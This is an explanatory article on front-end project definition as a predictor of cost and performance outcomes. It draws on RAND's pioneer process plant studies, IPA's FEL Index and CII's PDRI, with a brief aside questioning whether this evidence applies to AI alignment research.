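# Front-end definition as a predictor of project success: evidence from industry, defense and NASA, and its bearing on AI alignment research

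## What is front-end definition?

Front-end definition is how completely the planners of a large project have settled its scope, site, design and execution plan before the owner commits most of the money. Chemical plants, offshore platforms, weapon systems and spacecraft all go through a period of study, design and estimating that ends in a formal decision to build. Industry calls this staged work front-end loading, or FEL. *‘Enhanced front-end loading’ aims for assurance in project planning* (Westney and Dahl, 2019) reports that oil and gas companies have for several decades treated FEL as essential for assuring owners that a project will meet their expectations on cost, start-up date and output.

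The claim at issue is that a measurement of a project's definition, taken at approval, predicts how the project will turn out years later. This is a stronger claim than that planning is useful. Independent Project Analysis (IPA), a consultancy that benchmarks industrial projects for their owners, scores definition with its FEL Index and describes the score as "highly predictive of project outcomes". IPA also sells the scoring, so the evidence for that claim deserves a close look.

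Most tests of the claim that front-end definition predicts project success have been on process plants, weapon programs and space missions, where planners can at least describe in advance what they mean to build. The claim may or may not hold for research whose method nobody knows at the start. AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, is at least partly research of that kind.

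### One plant, from business idea to start-up

An imaginary company makes an industrial solvent from petroleum and thinks it could make the same solvent from wood waste. The money figures that follow are illustrative.

The first phase, FEL 1, is mainly the responsibility of the business side. IPA's *Defending the Front-End Loading (FEL) 1 Gate* describes it as a structured way to work out what the opportunity is, how best to take it, whether the likely benefit justifies more work, and whether other projects would be a better use of the money. The solvent company spends $2 million on this phase and produces a demand forecast, a rough capacity of 100,000 tonnes a year, three possible sites, two possible processes, and a cost estimate of $400 million. Some companies attach an uncertainty of plus or minus 50 percent to estimates at this point, which here would mean a range of $200 million to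 $600 million.

In FEL 2 the company develops the scope, mostly by ruling out alternatives. It picks the site next to a paper mill, chooses one of the two processes, and sets a firm capacity. Engineers draw the flow of material through the plant, size the main equipment, and discover that the site needs a new power line. Total spending reaches $7 million, and the cost estimate rises to $460 million, with a narrower range.

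FEL 3 prepares the project for execution. Engineers test the soil, fix the layout, specify the major vessels and pumps, and collect suppliers' quotes, while managers apply for permits and write a construction schedule. By IPA's definition, front-end loading is incomplete until the team has a full design basis package, the set of documents from which detailed design can start. The company has now spent $20 million, and the project's estimated cost is $500 million.

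The board then approves the project and releases the remaining $480 million, a step that industry calls authorization or the final investment decision. *Front End Loading* (Newman, Begg and Welsh, 2016) defines front-end loading as putting significant effort into the phases that lead up to this decision. Front-end work usually costs between 1 and 7 percent of the whole project (4 percent here), yet it determines most of what the rest of the money will buy. Changing the plan before approval means new drawings, while changing it afterwards may mean scrapping a reactor that a fabricator has already welded. IPA separately counts "major late changes", which are departures from the planned configuration, objectives or functions that come after approval and significantly affect cost or schedule.

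Detailed engineering and construction take about three more years. Halfway through, the company has spent perhaps $250 million and knows what most of the equipment actually costs, but it has learned almost nothing new about whether the plant will work. It finds that out at start-up, after it has spent the money.

The terms for front-end definition vary considerably from firm to firm. The Construction Industry Institute's *Project Definition Rating Index (PDRI) Overview* uses "front end planning" and lists "pre-project planning", "advance planning" and "sanctioning" among the other names for the same or closely related work.

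### The same phases in defense and at NASA

Government agencies divide the work differently, but each has a decision point roughly equivalent to the board's. The table uses the phase names from the US Defense Department's instruction for major weapon programs (DoD, 2020) and NASA's project management handbook (NASA, 2014).

| What happens | Industry | US Defense Department | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
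| Planners establish the need and compare ways to meet it | FEL 1, opportunity assessment | Materiel Solution Analysis, ending at Milestone A | Pre-Phase A, Concept Studies |
| They choose a concept and work on its riskiest technology | FEL 2, scope development | Technology Maturation and Risk Reduction, from Milestone A to Milestone B | Phase A, Concept and Technology Development |
| They complete a preliminary design and a plan | FEL 3, preparation for execution | Later part of the same phase | Phase B, Preliminary Design and Technology Completion |
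| **Approval** | Final investment decision, or authorization | Milestone B, development start | Key decision point C, or confirmation |
| Engineers finish the design, then build and test | Detailed engineering, construction, start-up | Engineering and Manufacturing Development, then production after Milestone C | Phase C, Final Design and Fabrication; Phase D, System Assembly, Integration and Test, Launch and Checkout |

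Milestone A lets a program start maturing its technology and sets the strategy for doing so. At Milestone B, DoD requires the program to show that it has reduced every source of risk enough to support a commitment to design, development and production. NASA's equivalent comes at the end of what it calls formulation. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, explains in *NASA* (2026) that the project team should by then have finished developing its technology and completed a preliminary design. NASA also sets cost and schedule baselines at this point, and GAO later judges the project against them. Under *NID 7120.148*, a NASA interim directive of December 2024, the official who gives approval commits to a cost plan spread over the coming years.

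The rows match only approximately. A company builds its solvent plant once, whereas the Defense Department may develop one aircraft and then buy several hundred, so it makes another decision, Milestone C, before production begins. The milestones also apply to only one of the department's routes for buying weapons. The department has had six routes since January 2020, including a "middle tier" meant to finish within five years, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) describes another round of reform under way.

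### Scope, technology and process knowledge

Someone who calls a project well defined could mean several things, and conflating them causes much confusion. Scope definition is how far the team has settled what it will build, where, how and in what order. Technology maturity is whether anyone has shown that the technology works, and under what conditions. Process knowledge is whether the engineers know the physical and chemical relations that govern the system well enough to calculate how it will respond to a change.

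At approval, the solvent plant has excellent scope definition. The site, layout, equipment list and construction schedule are settled. The plant's technology is moderately mature, because a pilot unit has made one tonne of solvent a day for six months but the full plant has to make about 300 tonnes a day.

Its process knowledge is poor. Tar coated the walls of the pilot reactor every few weeks. The operators found that a burst of hotter gas cleared it, and they carried on. Nobody has worked out which compounds form the tar, or whether it builds up faster in a wider vessel or with wetter wood. The engineers therefore cannot calculate how often a reactor 300 times larger will clog, and can only guess at its output. Another year of drawing pipes would make the drawings more exact but would not improve that guess.

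If the company had stayed with petroleum, the position at the end of FEL 1 would have been the reverse. Its chemists understand that reaction, and its existing plants show that the technology works. But the scope definition would have been weak, because the company had three candidate sites and no soil tests, and more front-end work is the remedy for that.

A technology can mature long before people understand the principles behind it. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines pumped water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of how much work an engine can get from heat. In the meantime, people improved the engines largely by trial and error.

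GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) draws a related distinction between developing a technology and developing a product that uses it. It sets out three "knowledge points" for a new product: the available technology matches the customer's requirements, the design can meet its performance requirements, and the manufacturer can produce the product within cost, schedule and quality targets. The first concerns technology maturity, while the other two are closer to scope definition. A program could reach all three even if no one could explain why its technology works.

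### Technology readiness levels

Technology maturity has the most widely used scale of these kinds of early knowledge. NASA introduced technology readiness levels (TRLs) in the 1980s with seven steps and later expanded them to nine, according to the National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels*. GAO uses TRLs to judge whether weapon programs began development too early. A shortened form of GAO's current version follows.

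| TRL | What people have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles, for example in paper studies |
| 2 | Proposed a practical application, still speculative |
| 3 | Tested the critical functions separately, by analysis and in the laboratory |
| 4 | Made the basic components work together in a laboratory, in rough form |
| 5 | Tested the components together with realistic supporting parts, in a simulated environment |
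| 6 | Demonstrated a representative model or prototype in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype at or near the planned system in real operating conditions, such as in an aircraft or in space |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it through tests |
| 9 | Used the actual system successfully on real missions |

TRL numbers only give an order. The step from 6 to 7 may take ten times the effort of the step from 3 to 4, so averages of TRLs mean little. Each level also applies to only one technology in one setting. A project that depends on ten technologies has ten levels, and high levels for nine of them don't help much if the tenth is at 3 and the project can't work without it.

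Assigning a level also takes judgment, and weak process knowledge can make a technology look more mature than it is. The solvent company would probably claim TRL 6 for its reactor, arguing that the pilot unit is a representative prototype. But whether a small reactor represents a large one depends on how the tar behaves at full size, which nobody understands.

### Four measures of how a project turned out

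Suppose the company spends $690 million to finish the plant, and $40 million of that is due to general inflation since approval. Cost growth is the actual cost, with inflation removed, divided by the estimated cost, minus one. Here that is 650/500 − 1, or 30 percent.

Cost growth depends as much on the estimate chosen as on the final cost. Against the FEL 1 estimate of $400 million, the same plant's cost grew by about 63 percent. Comparisons therefore need a common starting point, normally the estimate at approval. For weapons, GAO generally uses the estimate made at Milestone B.

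IPA measures schedule slip the same way, by comparing the actual duration of engineering and construction with the duration authorized at approval. If the board approved 36 months and the work took 45, the slip is 9 months, or 25 percent.

Cost competitiveness compares a project's cost with that of its peers, regardless of the estimate. If similar plants cost $520 million on average, the solvent plant scores 650/520, or 1.25. Anything above 1.00 on IPA's index indicates overspending. The two cost measures can disagree. If the board had approved a padded estimate of $700 million, the same $650 million plant would have come in 7 percent under budget but still cost a quarter more than its peers. If a rival estimated $400 million and spent $480 million, its plant would show 20 percent cost growth but be 8 percent cheaper than average. Cost growth partly measures the quality of the estimate, so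 a company can improve its result by asking for more money at the start.

Performance is how well the finished thing works. For a plant, the usual measure is output as a share of design capacity, so a plant designed to produce 100,000 tonnes a year that produces 70,000 is at 70 percent. Weapons and spacecraft have no single equivalent, so analysts look at whether the system meets its requirements.

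### What the statistics mean

Most of the evidence on front-end definition consists of correlations and regressions. For example, an analyst might take fifty finished plants, count how many of ten planning items (such as a soil survey, an equipment list and a construction schedule) the owner of each had left unsettled at approval, and plot each plant's count against its cost growth.

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely the dots follow a straight line. At +1 they all lie on a rising line, and at 0 they have no straight-line tendency. A correlation of 0.6 is fairly strong for data of this kind, but it doesn't measure how steep the line is. The dots could lie exactly on a line so shallow that definition hardly affected project budgets.

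Steepness is what a regression coefficient measures. Regression finds the line that passes closest to the dots, for instance:

predicted cost growth = 10% + 5% × (number of unsettled items)

The coefficient of 5 means that plants with one more unsettled item had, on average, cost growth 5 percentage points higher. If the analyst adds other variables, such as plant size, the coefficient is the average difference between plants that are alike in those respects. In neither case does it show that settling one more item would have reduced cost growth by 5 points, because companies with skilled engineers may both plan well and build well.

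R-squared is the share of the variation in the outcome that the equation accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

With a single predictor, R-squared, the share of variation explained, equals the correlation squared, so a correlation of 0.6 explains 36 percent of the variation. Because that share is calculated from squared differences, the typical miss shrinks by less than 36 percent. If cost growth across the fifty plants has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the equation cuts the typical miss to 25 × √(1 − 0.36), or 20 points. For a plant with four unsettled items, the equation predicts 30 percent cost growth, but an actual result of 10 or 50 percent would not be surprising. A relationship like this can be very useful to a company with a hundred projects, but it helps only modestly in judging a single project.

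R-squared also overstates how well an equation predicts when an analyst computes it on the same projects used to fit the equation. A straight line through two plants always has an R-squared of 1, and an equation with nine variables fitted to ten plants almost always does too. The better test is how well the equation predicts projects that were not used to fit it. Charts of averages can also make a relationship look stronger than it is. If the analyst sorts the fifty plants into five groups by level of front-end definition and plots only each group's average, the five dots may climb in a neat line while individual plants scatter as widely as before.

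## What did RAND's study of first-of-a-kind plants find?

In the 1970s, cost estimates for plants that would make liquid fuel from coal and oil shale kept rising, even after adjusting for inflation. The US Department of Energy paid RAND, a nonprofit research organization, to find out why.

RAND began by reviewing the existing literature. *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979) compared estimating errors in weapons, public works and process plants. The main factors in all three were how fully planners had defined the system when they made the estimate, how much its scope changed afterwards, and how much new technology it contained. Estimates had risen sharply for all ten energy projects that the team examined, and three of the four plants that had been built ran poorly. Analysts had already fitted equations to the cost histories of weapon programs,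 but nobody had done so in any detail for process plants, and people in the industry disagreed about which causes mattered most.

### Forty-four plants and 106 estimates

For *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) collected confidential records from 34 companies, including 13 chemical firms and 10 oil firms. The records covered 44 commercial-scale plants in the United States and Canada, which together had cost about $7.5 billion in 1980 dollars. Too few synthetic fuel plants existed to study, so RAND asked for similar plants, meaning fairly large ones that used some new technology and processed solids or liquids rather than gases. It also accepted some standard plants as a baseline. Each plant's records contained more than 400 items, and companies estimated that each set took about six months and $10,000 to assemble.

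The companies had the final say over which plants to submit, though RAND asked them not to pick a plant solely because its cost or output had differed greatly from the plan. The 44 plants were all completed, so the sample excludes abandoned projects. Nondisclosure agreements barred RAND from publishing anything that might identify a plant, so it published no scatter plots, and outsiders can't refit the equations.

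Forty of the plants had usable cost histories, with a total of 106 estimates and between one and five per plant. The outcome measure was the estimate ratio, or estimated cost divided by actual cost. The imaginary solvent plant, which was estimated at $500 million and cost $650 million after removing inflation, would have a ratio of 0.77, equivalent to 30 percent cost growth.

Before calculating the ratios, the team took out causes that no estimator could have foreseen. It replaced the inflation that each estimate assumed with the inflation that actually occurred. It subtracted the reported cost of new regulations, strikes, bad weather and shortages if they came after the estimate. Where an owner had changed the plant's capacity, the team rescaled the estimate with an old engineering rule:

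adjusted estimate = original estimate × (final capacity / original capacity)^0.6

A plant with twice the capacity costs about 1.5 times as much under this rule. The exponent was 0.9 where the owner had added parallel production lines instead of enlarging a single one. Only nine estimates needed rescaling.

These external causes mattered less than many people in the industry believed. The average estimate fell 27 percent short of the actual cost, and inflation, regulation, scope changes and bad luck together accounted for only about a quarter of that gap. Merrow and colleagues had expected changes in regulation to be a major cause and admit that they were "almost completely wrong". Regulation did make plants more expensive in the 1970s, but estimators had mostly anticipated the new rules and included their cost.

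### How far off the estimates were

With the external causes removed, the estimates still ran low at every stage.

| Class | When the company made the estimate | Accuracy usually expected | Average estimate ratio | Standard deviation | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | During R&D | ±40% | 0.49 | 0.23 | 7 |
| 1 | Before the end of project definition | ±30% | 0.62 | 0.23 | 18 |
| 2 | At the end of project definition | ±20% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 30 |
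| 3 | With at least 30% of engineering complete | ±10% | 0.83 | 0.12 | 27 |
| 4 | With engineering nearly complete | ±5% | 0.93 | 0.08 | 24 |

The average plant in this sample cost about twice its earliest estimate, although the expected ranges assume that an estimate is as likely to be high as low. Approval usually came at Class 2 or Class 3, where ratios of 0.78 and 0.83 correspond to cost growth of roughly 28 and 20 percent. A company could not fix the early estimates by multiplying them by a standard factor, because their accuracy varied too much. A Class 1 estimate one standard deviation below the average covered about 40 percent of the actual cost, and an estimate one standard deviation above it covered 85 percent.

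The table may make the companies' estimates look slightly more accurate than they were. In a number of cases, managers had rejected an estimate as too high, and the estimators had cut the contingency or replaced cautious assumptions with hopeful ones. RAND left these reduced estimates out of the analysis, and they were routinely less accurate than the originals.

Some of the improvement from Class 0 to Class 4 is almost automatic. By the time engineering is nearly complete, the company has firm bids from suppliers and has already spent some of the money, which the estimate includes. Anything that rises steadily during a project will therefore correlate with the estimate ratio, whether or not it helps, and this matters for how RAND measured definition.

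### How RAND scored definition

RAND's variable, PROJECT DEFINITION, is the sum of two scores. The first is the level of engineering at the time of the estimate, from 1 for a completed design specification to 4 for a mere screening study. The second is the average of four scores for information about the site:

- the layout of units on and off the site
- soil and water conditions
- environmental requirements
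- health and safety requirements

Each item gets a 1 if the estimate was based on completed work, 2 for preliminary work, 3 for an assumption, and 4 if the estimators did not use the information. The total is the engineering score plus the average of the site scores. It runs from 2, the best possible, to 8, when the company has no site and has done no engineering. For example, a limited design study, which scores 3, with site scores of 2, 2, 3 and 3, which average 2.5, has a total of 5.5. The average total across the 106 estimates was 3.8.

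The correlations among the components averaged nearly 0.7, and changing which site items went into the score made very little difference, so the data can't show which item matters most. Soil surveys might be crucial, or they might be something that careful companies do along with everything else.

A more serious difficulty is that PROJECT DEFINITION mixes diligence with timing. Merrow and colleagues point out that the level of engineering depends on the stage a project has reached, whereas the amount of site information depends partly on what the company chose to spend. An estimate can score 2 because the owner was unusually thorough or because the project was nearly built. The claim that definition at approval predicts outcomes is about differences between projects at the same decision point, and RAND did not publish a separate equation for estimates made at that point. The companies did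 differ a great deal in practice. Some worked through long checklists before any authorization, and others had essentially no definition stage.

### The cost equation

RAND fitted this equation to the 106 estimates:

estimate ratio = 1.12196 − 0.00297 × PCTNEW − 0.02125 × IMPURITIES − 0.01137 × COMPLEXITY + 0.00111 × INCLUSIVENESS − 0.04011 × PROJECT DEFINITION

If the process is still in R&D, the last coefficient is 0.06361 instead of 0.04011.

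| Variable | What it measures | Range | Sample average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCTNEW | Percentage of the estimated cost in technology that no one has used commercially | 0 to 100 | 28.7 |
| IMPURITIES | How much trouble the build-up of impurities caused during development, as rated by company engineers | 0 to 5 | 2.3 |
| COMPLEXITY | Number of continuously linked process steps | 1 or more | 5.7 |
| INCLUSIVENESS | Percentage of three items that the estimate covers: land, initial stocks of parts and catalysts, and staff costs before opening | 0 to 100 | 35.8 |
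| PROJECT DEFINITION | Engineering and site information, as above | 2 to 8 | 3.8 |

RAND suspected that the three items in INCLUSIVENESS reflected how detailed the whole estimate was, since land and spare parts are unlikely to explain much misestimation by themselves. The items may also have reflected differences in how companies keep their accounts.

Consider a plant with half its estimated cost in new technology (PCTNEW 50), moderate trouble with impurities (3), six linked steps, and an estimate that covers one of the three items (33). Everything except definition comes to

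1.12196 − 0.14850 − 0.06375 − 0.06822 + 0.03663 = 0.878

What remains is to subtract the term for definition, which shrinks as the project advances. Suppose the plant will eventually cost $1 billion.

| State of the project | Term for definition | Predicted estimate ratio | Estimate the owner would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process in R&D, definition 7 | 7 × 0.06361 = 0.445 | 0.43 | $430 million |
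| Process in R&D, definition 4 | 4 × 0.06361 = 0.254 | 0.62 | $620 million |
| R&D finished, definition 4 | 4 × 0.04011 = 0.160 | 0.72 | $720 million |
| R&D finished, definition 2 | 2 × 0.04011 = 0.080 | 0.80 | $800 million |

Even with the best possible definition score, the owner of this plant should expect to spend 25 percent more than the estimate. Novelty accounts for nearly all of that overrun. If the same plant used only proven technology and had no trouble with impurities, the predicted ratio at full definition would be 1.01, so the estimate would be accurate. The two novelty terms together lower the ratio by 0.21, and more site work or drafting would not change that.

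The equation fits closely, with an R-squared of 0.83 and a standard error of 0.083, and 83 percent of the estimates fall within 10 percentage points of the prediction. A simpler version with only PCTNEW, IMPURITIES and PROJECT DEFINITION reached an R-squared of 0.73, so most of the explanatory power comes from new technology and definition.

Like cost growth, the estimate ratio depends partly on the quality of the estimate. If a soil survey reveals a swamp under the proposed site, the company might raise its estimate to cover the foundations, which improves the ratio without making the plant cost less. It might instead move the plant and save money, but the ratio would improve in either case. RAND's result is therefore strong evidence that better-defined estimates are more accurate, but much weaker evidence that better definition makes a plant more cost-competitive.

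The less a company knows about a project, the cheaper the project looks, so directly comparing estimates for different technologies favors the newest and least defined one. Merrow and colleagues found that some firms tried to compensate by demanding after-tax returns of 25 to 40 percent from plants with unproven technology. This offsets the average bias but doesn't distinguish risky new processes from fairly safe ones.

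### Definition when R&D is unfinished

The equation's two coefficients for PROJECT DEFINITION bear more directly on research than any other part of the study. RAND sorted processes into four stages of development and counted the first two, small laboratory experiments and a coordinated development program, as still in R&D. It counted R&D as finished once a company was running pilot work and had enough data to start designing a commercial unit. Each point on the definition scale lowered the estimate ratio by 0.064 for processes still in R&D and by 0.040 for those that had finished it.

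Taken literally, the equation implies that definition work helps more during R&D. Moving from 7 to 4 on the scale raises the ratio by 0.19 for a process in R&D and by 0.12 for one beyond it. RAND's interpretation was nearly the opposite: information about the project may be less useful to estimators until they understand the process better. The equation can't show which reading is right, because it has no separate term for unfinished R&D. If immature processes have lower ratios at every level of definition, that difference would have to appear in this equation as a steeper slope. The equation does show that, at any level of definition, estimates ran lower for processes still in R&D, with the largest gap for the least defined projects.

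RAND also found that no estimate in the sample reached full definition until after R&D was complete. This is largely because engineers size a plant's vessels, pumps and pipes from its heat and mass balances, the equations that track how much energy and material flows in and out of each step. Until the chemistry is settled, those flows are uncertain, and so are the equipment list and layout. Environmental requirements may also stay vague, because nobody knows exactly what the plant will discharge. In some projects, trying to define the plant exposed technical questions that sent the process back to R&D.

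This finding comes partly from how RAND drew up its scales. A top definition score requires a completed design specification, which is also one of the marks of a fully developed process. But there is also a practical reason that would hold under any sensible scoring. A company can buy a soil survey at any time, but it can't draw the final layout of a process it doesn't yet understand. A good definition score is therefore partly a sign of effort and partly a sign that the main technical questions have already been answered.

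### What predicted whether the plants worked

A plant can be built close to budget and still produce far less than planned. RAND measured performance as average output in months 7 to 12 after start-up, as a percentage of design capacity, which excludes the usual problems of the first six months. Financial plans typically assumed 85 to 95 percent. The 43 plants with production records averaged 72 percent, 22 of them fell below 85 percent, and 23 percent produced less than half their design capacity. The owners later lowered the official capacity of many plants in that last group, and most of those owners said they had lost money.

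Poor performance can easily cost more than a budget overrun. RAND calculated the oil price that a hypothetical $1.6 billion oil shale plant would need to earn a 15 percent return. The price was less than $40 a barrel if the plant ran at 85 percent of capacity, but more than $60 if it ran at 50 percent.

The performance equation is:

performance (%) = 85.77 − 9.69 × NEWSTEPS + 0.33 × BALANCE EQUATIONS − 4.12 × WASTE − 17.91 × SOLIDS

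NEWSTEPS is the number of process steps that contain commercially unproven technology. BALANCE EQUATIONS is the percentage of the plant's heat and mass balances that engineers took from data on earlier commercial plants. WASTE is a rating from 0 to 5 of how much trouble waste handling caused during development. SOLIDS is 1 if the plant mainly processes solid materials and 0 otherwise. The equation has an R-squared of 0.90 and a standard error of 9.3 percentage points.

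The table shows the calculation for two hypothetical plants. The easier one processes liquids and has one new step, and the harder one processes solids and has four.

| Term | Easier plant | Harder plant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| New steps | 1 step: −9.7 | 4 steps: −38.8 |
| Balances from earlier plants | 80%: +26.4 | 20%: +6.6 |
| Waste-handling trouble | rated 2: −8.2 | rated 3: −12.4 |
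| Solids | no: 0 | yes: −17.9 |
| **Predicted output, % of design capacity** | **94** | **23** |

The harder plant resembles the plants in the sample that ran below 40 percent of design capacity. Those plants had four or more new steps, and their engineers could base only a small part of the heat and mass balances on data from earlier plants.

Project definition does not appear in this equation, so the prediction for the harder plant would still be 23 percent even if its site survey, layout and permits were all complete. RAND had proposed from the beginning that new technology would affect both cost and performance, but it proposed only that definition would affect the accuracy of cost estimates. Its published correlations with performance also leave out the definition score. An appendix reports that no other variable correlated significantly with what the performance equation left unexplained.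 This is some evidence that definition had little to add, but it is not a direct test.

Of the variables that do appear, BALANCE EQUATIONS surprised the team most. Its correlation with performance was 0.76, the highest of any variable RAND listed. NEWSTEPS alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in performance, and adding BALANCE EQUATIONS raised that to 80 percent. The two variables were not significantly correlated with each other. RAND guessed that the balance equations showed where in the plant the new steps were. If the only new step in a ten-step plant is the last, engineers can take nearly all the flows from experience, but if it is the first, they have to guess what comes out of it, and their estimates for every later step depend on that guess.

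This percentage is the study's closest measure of process knowledge, but it counts only balances drawn from earlier plants, not those that engineers had calculated from theory. The result shows that data from working plants predicted success, but not how well a very good theory would have done instead. RAND thought weak theory caused much of the trouble with solids, whose behavior engineers understand less well than that of liquids and gases. The 15 plants that handled solids averaged 49 percent of design capacity, against 84 percent for the other 28. Only 26 percent of their balances came from earlier plants, compared with 69 percent for the others.

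Several plausible predictors added no predictive power. Bigger plants did no worse than smaller ones. More complex plants did no worse after controlling for the other variables, presumably because proven steps seldom fail however many a plant has. The number of new steps mattered, not their cost, since a cheap new step can shut down a plant as easily as an expensive one. RAND also found no relationship between pilot plants and either cost accuracy or performance, although gaps in the data weakened that comparison.

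### How much the equations can bear

An R-squared of 0.90 is remarkably high for data on industrial projects, but there are reasons to expect the equations to do worse on new plants. RAND judged the fit on the same plants it used to choose and estimate the equations. To predict performance, the team tried some two dozen variables, several of which measured the same thing in different ways, and kept the four that worked best together across 43 plants. In the cost equation, a rating for corrosion would have done nearly as well as the one for impurities, and the three items in INCLUSIVENESS came from a checklist of more than twenty. Picking variables after seeing the data makes a fit look better than it is. It would be very unlikely to produce an R-squared of 0.90 by chance alone, so the broad pattern is probably real, but the exact coefficients are less reliable.

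The cost equation also treats its 106 estimates as independent, although they come from only 40 plants. Estimates of the same plant tend to be wrong for the same reasons, so the effective sample is smaller than 106 and the results are somewhat less statistically significant than RAND reports.

Hindsight could also have biased the ratings for impurities and waste handling, because companies filled them in between 1978 and 1980, after the plants had started up. An engineer who knows that a plant clogged for a year may remember its development as harder than it seemed at the time. RAND argued that planners can score the variables early, and when its team applied the difficulty scales to projects still in development, engineers rarely disagreed by more than one point. That shows the ratings are fairly consistent, but not that engineers would have given the same ratings before they knew the outcome.

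Merrow and colleagues warned that the equation's coefficients would not apply exactly to other plants, that nobody could know how representative the sample was, and that predictions would be worse for plants far from the sample's averages. They advised companies to fit similar equations to their own records. They also foresaw that companies' responses to the study could make its predictions less accurate. Some firms had already begun adding contingency money because of the results, and anyone who then applied the equation to those estimates would correct for the same error twice.

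RAND nevertheless meant people to use the equations. *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (Horvath, 1983) explains how to score a plant and calculate its expected cost growth and performance. In *An Application of the Pioneer Plants Study Methodology*, Hess, Merrow and Pei (1987) tried the method on a first-of-a-kind magnetohydrodynamic power station, which would generate electricity by passing hot, electrically conducting gas through a magnetic field. They judged the results reasonable, though no such station existed to check them against. They concluded that wider use on advanced power plants would need data from four to six more projects and further statistical work.

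RAND couldn't estimate the cost of bad management and subtract it, as it had done with strikes, and the management characteristics it did collect were only weakly related to cost. Myers and Devey (1984), in *How Management Practices Can Affect Project Outcomes*, used the same database to examine management more closely, but they too had limited data and called their analysis exploratory. Management may therefore explain some of the effect attributed to definition. The team had the impression that attempts to save time or money on early planning were almost never worthwhile, and that owners had rushed several of the most delayed projects at the start. Testing such impressions properly required data on far more projects, which IPA, the consultancy that Merrow later founded, set out to collect.

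### Megaprojects

The plants in the 1981 study cost an average of $175 million in 1980 dollars. RAND's next large study, *Understanding the Outcomes of Mega-Projects* (Merrow, McDonnell and Arguden, 1988), covered 52 civilian projects that cost between $500 million and more than $10 billion in 1984 dollars. It examined what separated good outcomes from bad ones in cost, schedule and performance.

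They warn sponsors of two main dangers. One is new technology, and they recommend asking whether new equipment, construction methods or design approaches are essential to the project's purpose. This agrees well with the earlier study, which found that novelty made estimates less accurate and reduced plants' output. Companies in that study had often put several new steps into one plant when they could have introduced them one at a time.

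The other is the project's surroundings. The 1988 study recommends that sponsors widen the definition phase to systematically cover cultural, linguistic, legal and "especially political factors", and train managers to watch the institutions around the project as closely as the organization inside it. This seems to conflict with the 1981 result, in which unforeseen regulation and other outside events explained only a small part of the underestimation. Differences between the projects probably explain much of the discrepancy. The earlier sample consisted of private plants in two countries with established rules, and many process plants stand next to facilities the company already runs. A project costing several billion dollars can attract government attention and disrupt the surrounding region, so opposition and changes in the law are more likely and harder to absorb.

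The two studies also differ on what counts as project definition. In 1981 RAND treated a new regulation as bad luck and subtracted its cost. By 1988 it advised sponsors to investigate the legal and political setting before committing money, which implies that failing to anticipate a regulation is at least sometimes a failure of definition. The earlier data already contained a hint of this. Of the four site items in PROJECT DEFINITION, how thoroughly the company had worked out its environmental requirements correlated most closely with the estimate ratio.

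## What do Independent Project Analysis's data show?

Merrow founded IPA in 1987, and its staff have added projects to their database ever since. They have benchmarked more than 24,000 heavy industrial projects, according to *What Does It Take to Consistently Deliver Successful Capital Projects?* (2026), the National Association of Women in Construction's notice for its August 2026 talk. RAND's cost equation, by comparison, was based on data from 40 plants.

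IPA's analysts question project teams directly, and they evaluate many projects before the owner approves them. Hindsight could have influenced RAND's ratings, but it can't influence those early scores, because the analysts can't yet know whether a project will go over budget.

### How IPA scores definition

The FEL Index has three main components:

- site factors, which include soil conditions, the layout of the plant, permits, rules on using local labor and suppliers, and what the available contractors can do
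- engineering status, which is how far the design has got (for an oil platform, analysts look at the drawings of flows, pipes and instruments, and for the reservoir beneath it, at the geological models)
- project execution planning, a large part of which is the schedule

These details come from Pyrus Suite's *Creating A Project Definition Rating*, which documents a project-simulation tool by a former IPA analyst. RAND's score covered the first two components, and IPA added the third. According to Pyrus Suite, projects have the best outcomes when the owner's own team builds and manages a schedule that covers every discipline and links tasks to one another and to the people and equipment they need.

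The index runs from 3 (best) to 12. Adding three components, each scored from 1 to 4, would give that range, much as adding RAND's two scores gave 2 to 8. But IPA keeps its formula confidential, so outsiders don't know how much weight a missing soil survey carries compared with a missing schedule.

IPA divides the scale into five bands: Best Practical, Good, Fair, Poor and Inadequate. Best Practical usually covers scores from about 3.75 to 4.75, so IPA doesn't advise owners to aim for a perfect 3, presumably because the last few surveys and drawings cost more than they save.

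IPA set the boundaries between the bands by analyzing the outcomes of past projects, so the fair test is whether the bands also separate later projects by outcome.

Individual projects also vary widely around the trend. Pyrus Suite describes the relationship between the index and project outcomes as statistically very strong, but says results vary too much for anyone without access to IPA's data to predict a particular project's cost growth from its score. Both can be true because a large enough sample makes even a modest trend statistically significant.

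None of the three components covers process knowledge. The imaginary solvent plant would probably score close to 4, even though nobody understands how tar builds up in its reactor. IPA recognizes the problem. In *Industrial Megaprojects*, Merrow (2011) gives "basic data" a separate chapter, before the one on definition, and tells owners to get those data right before they start to design. These are facts such as whether an oil reservoir contains corrosive gas. Pyrus Suite warns that mistakes in basic data often cut production significantly until the owner adds more equipment, usually as a second project.

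IPA also sells a self-assessment version of the index. IPA's *FEL Toolbox* limits it to projects under $20 million that install no technology "brand new to the industry". The full index has no such published limit, but the restriction on the self-assessment suggests that IPA trusts a standard questionnaire less when the technology is new.

### A public alternative

The Construction Industry Institute (CII), a research consortium of companies that commission and build large projects, has its own score, the Project Definition Rating Index (PDRI). The PDRI's method is available to outsiders.

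| | FEL Index | PDRI for industrial projects |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 3 (best) to 12 | 70 (best) to 1,000 |
| What it covers | Site factors, engineering status, project execution planning | 70 elements, grouped into the basis of the decision, the basis of design, and the approach to execution |
| Source of the weights | Confidential | The opinions of industry experts |
| Usual target at approval | About 3.75 to 4.75 | Below 200 |

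Almost everything in the FEL Index also appears in the PDRI, apart from rules on local labor and suppliers. The PDRI also covers the project's objectives and any reviews meant to simplify the design, and IPA measures these separately.

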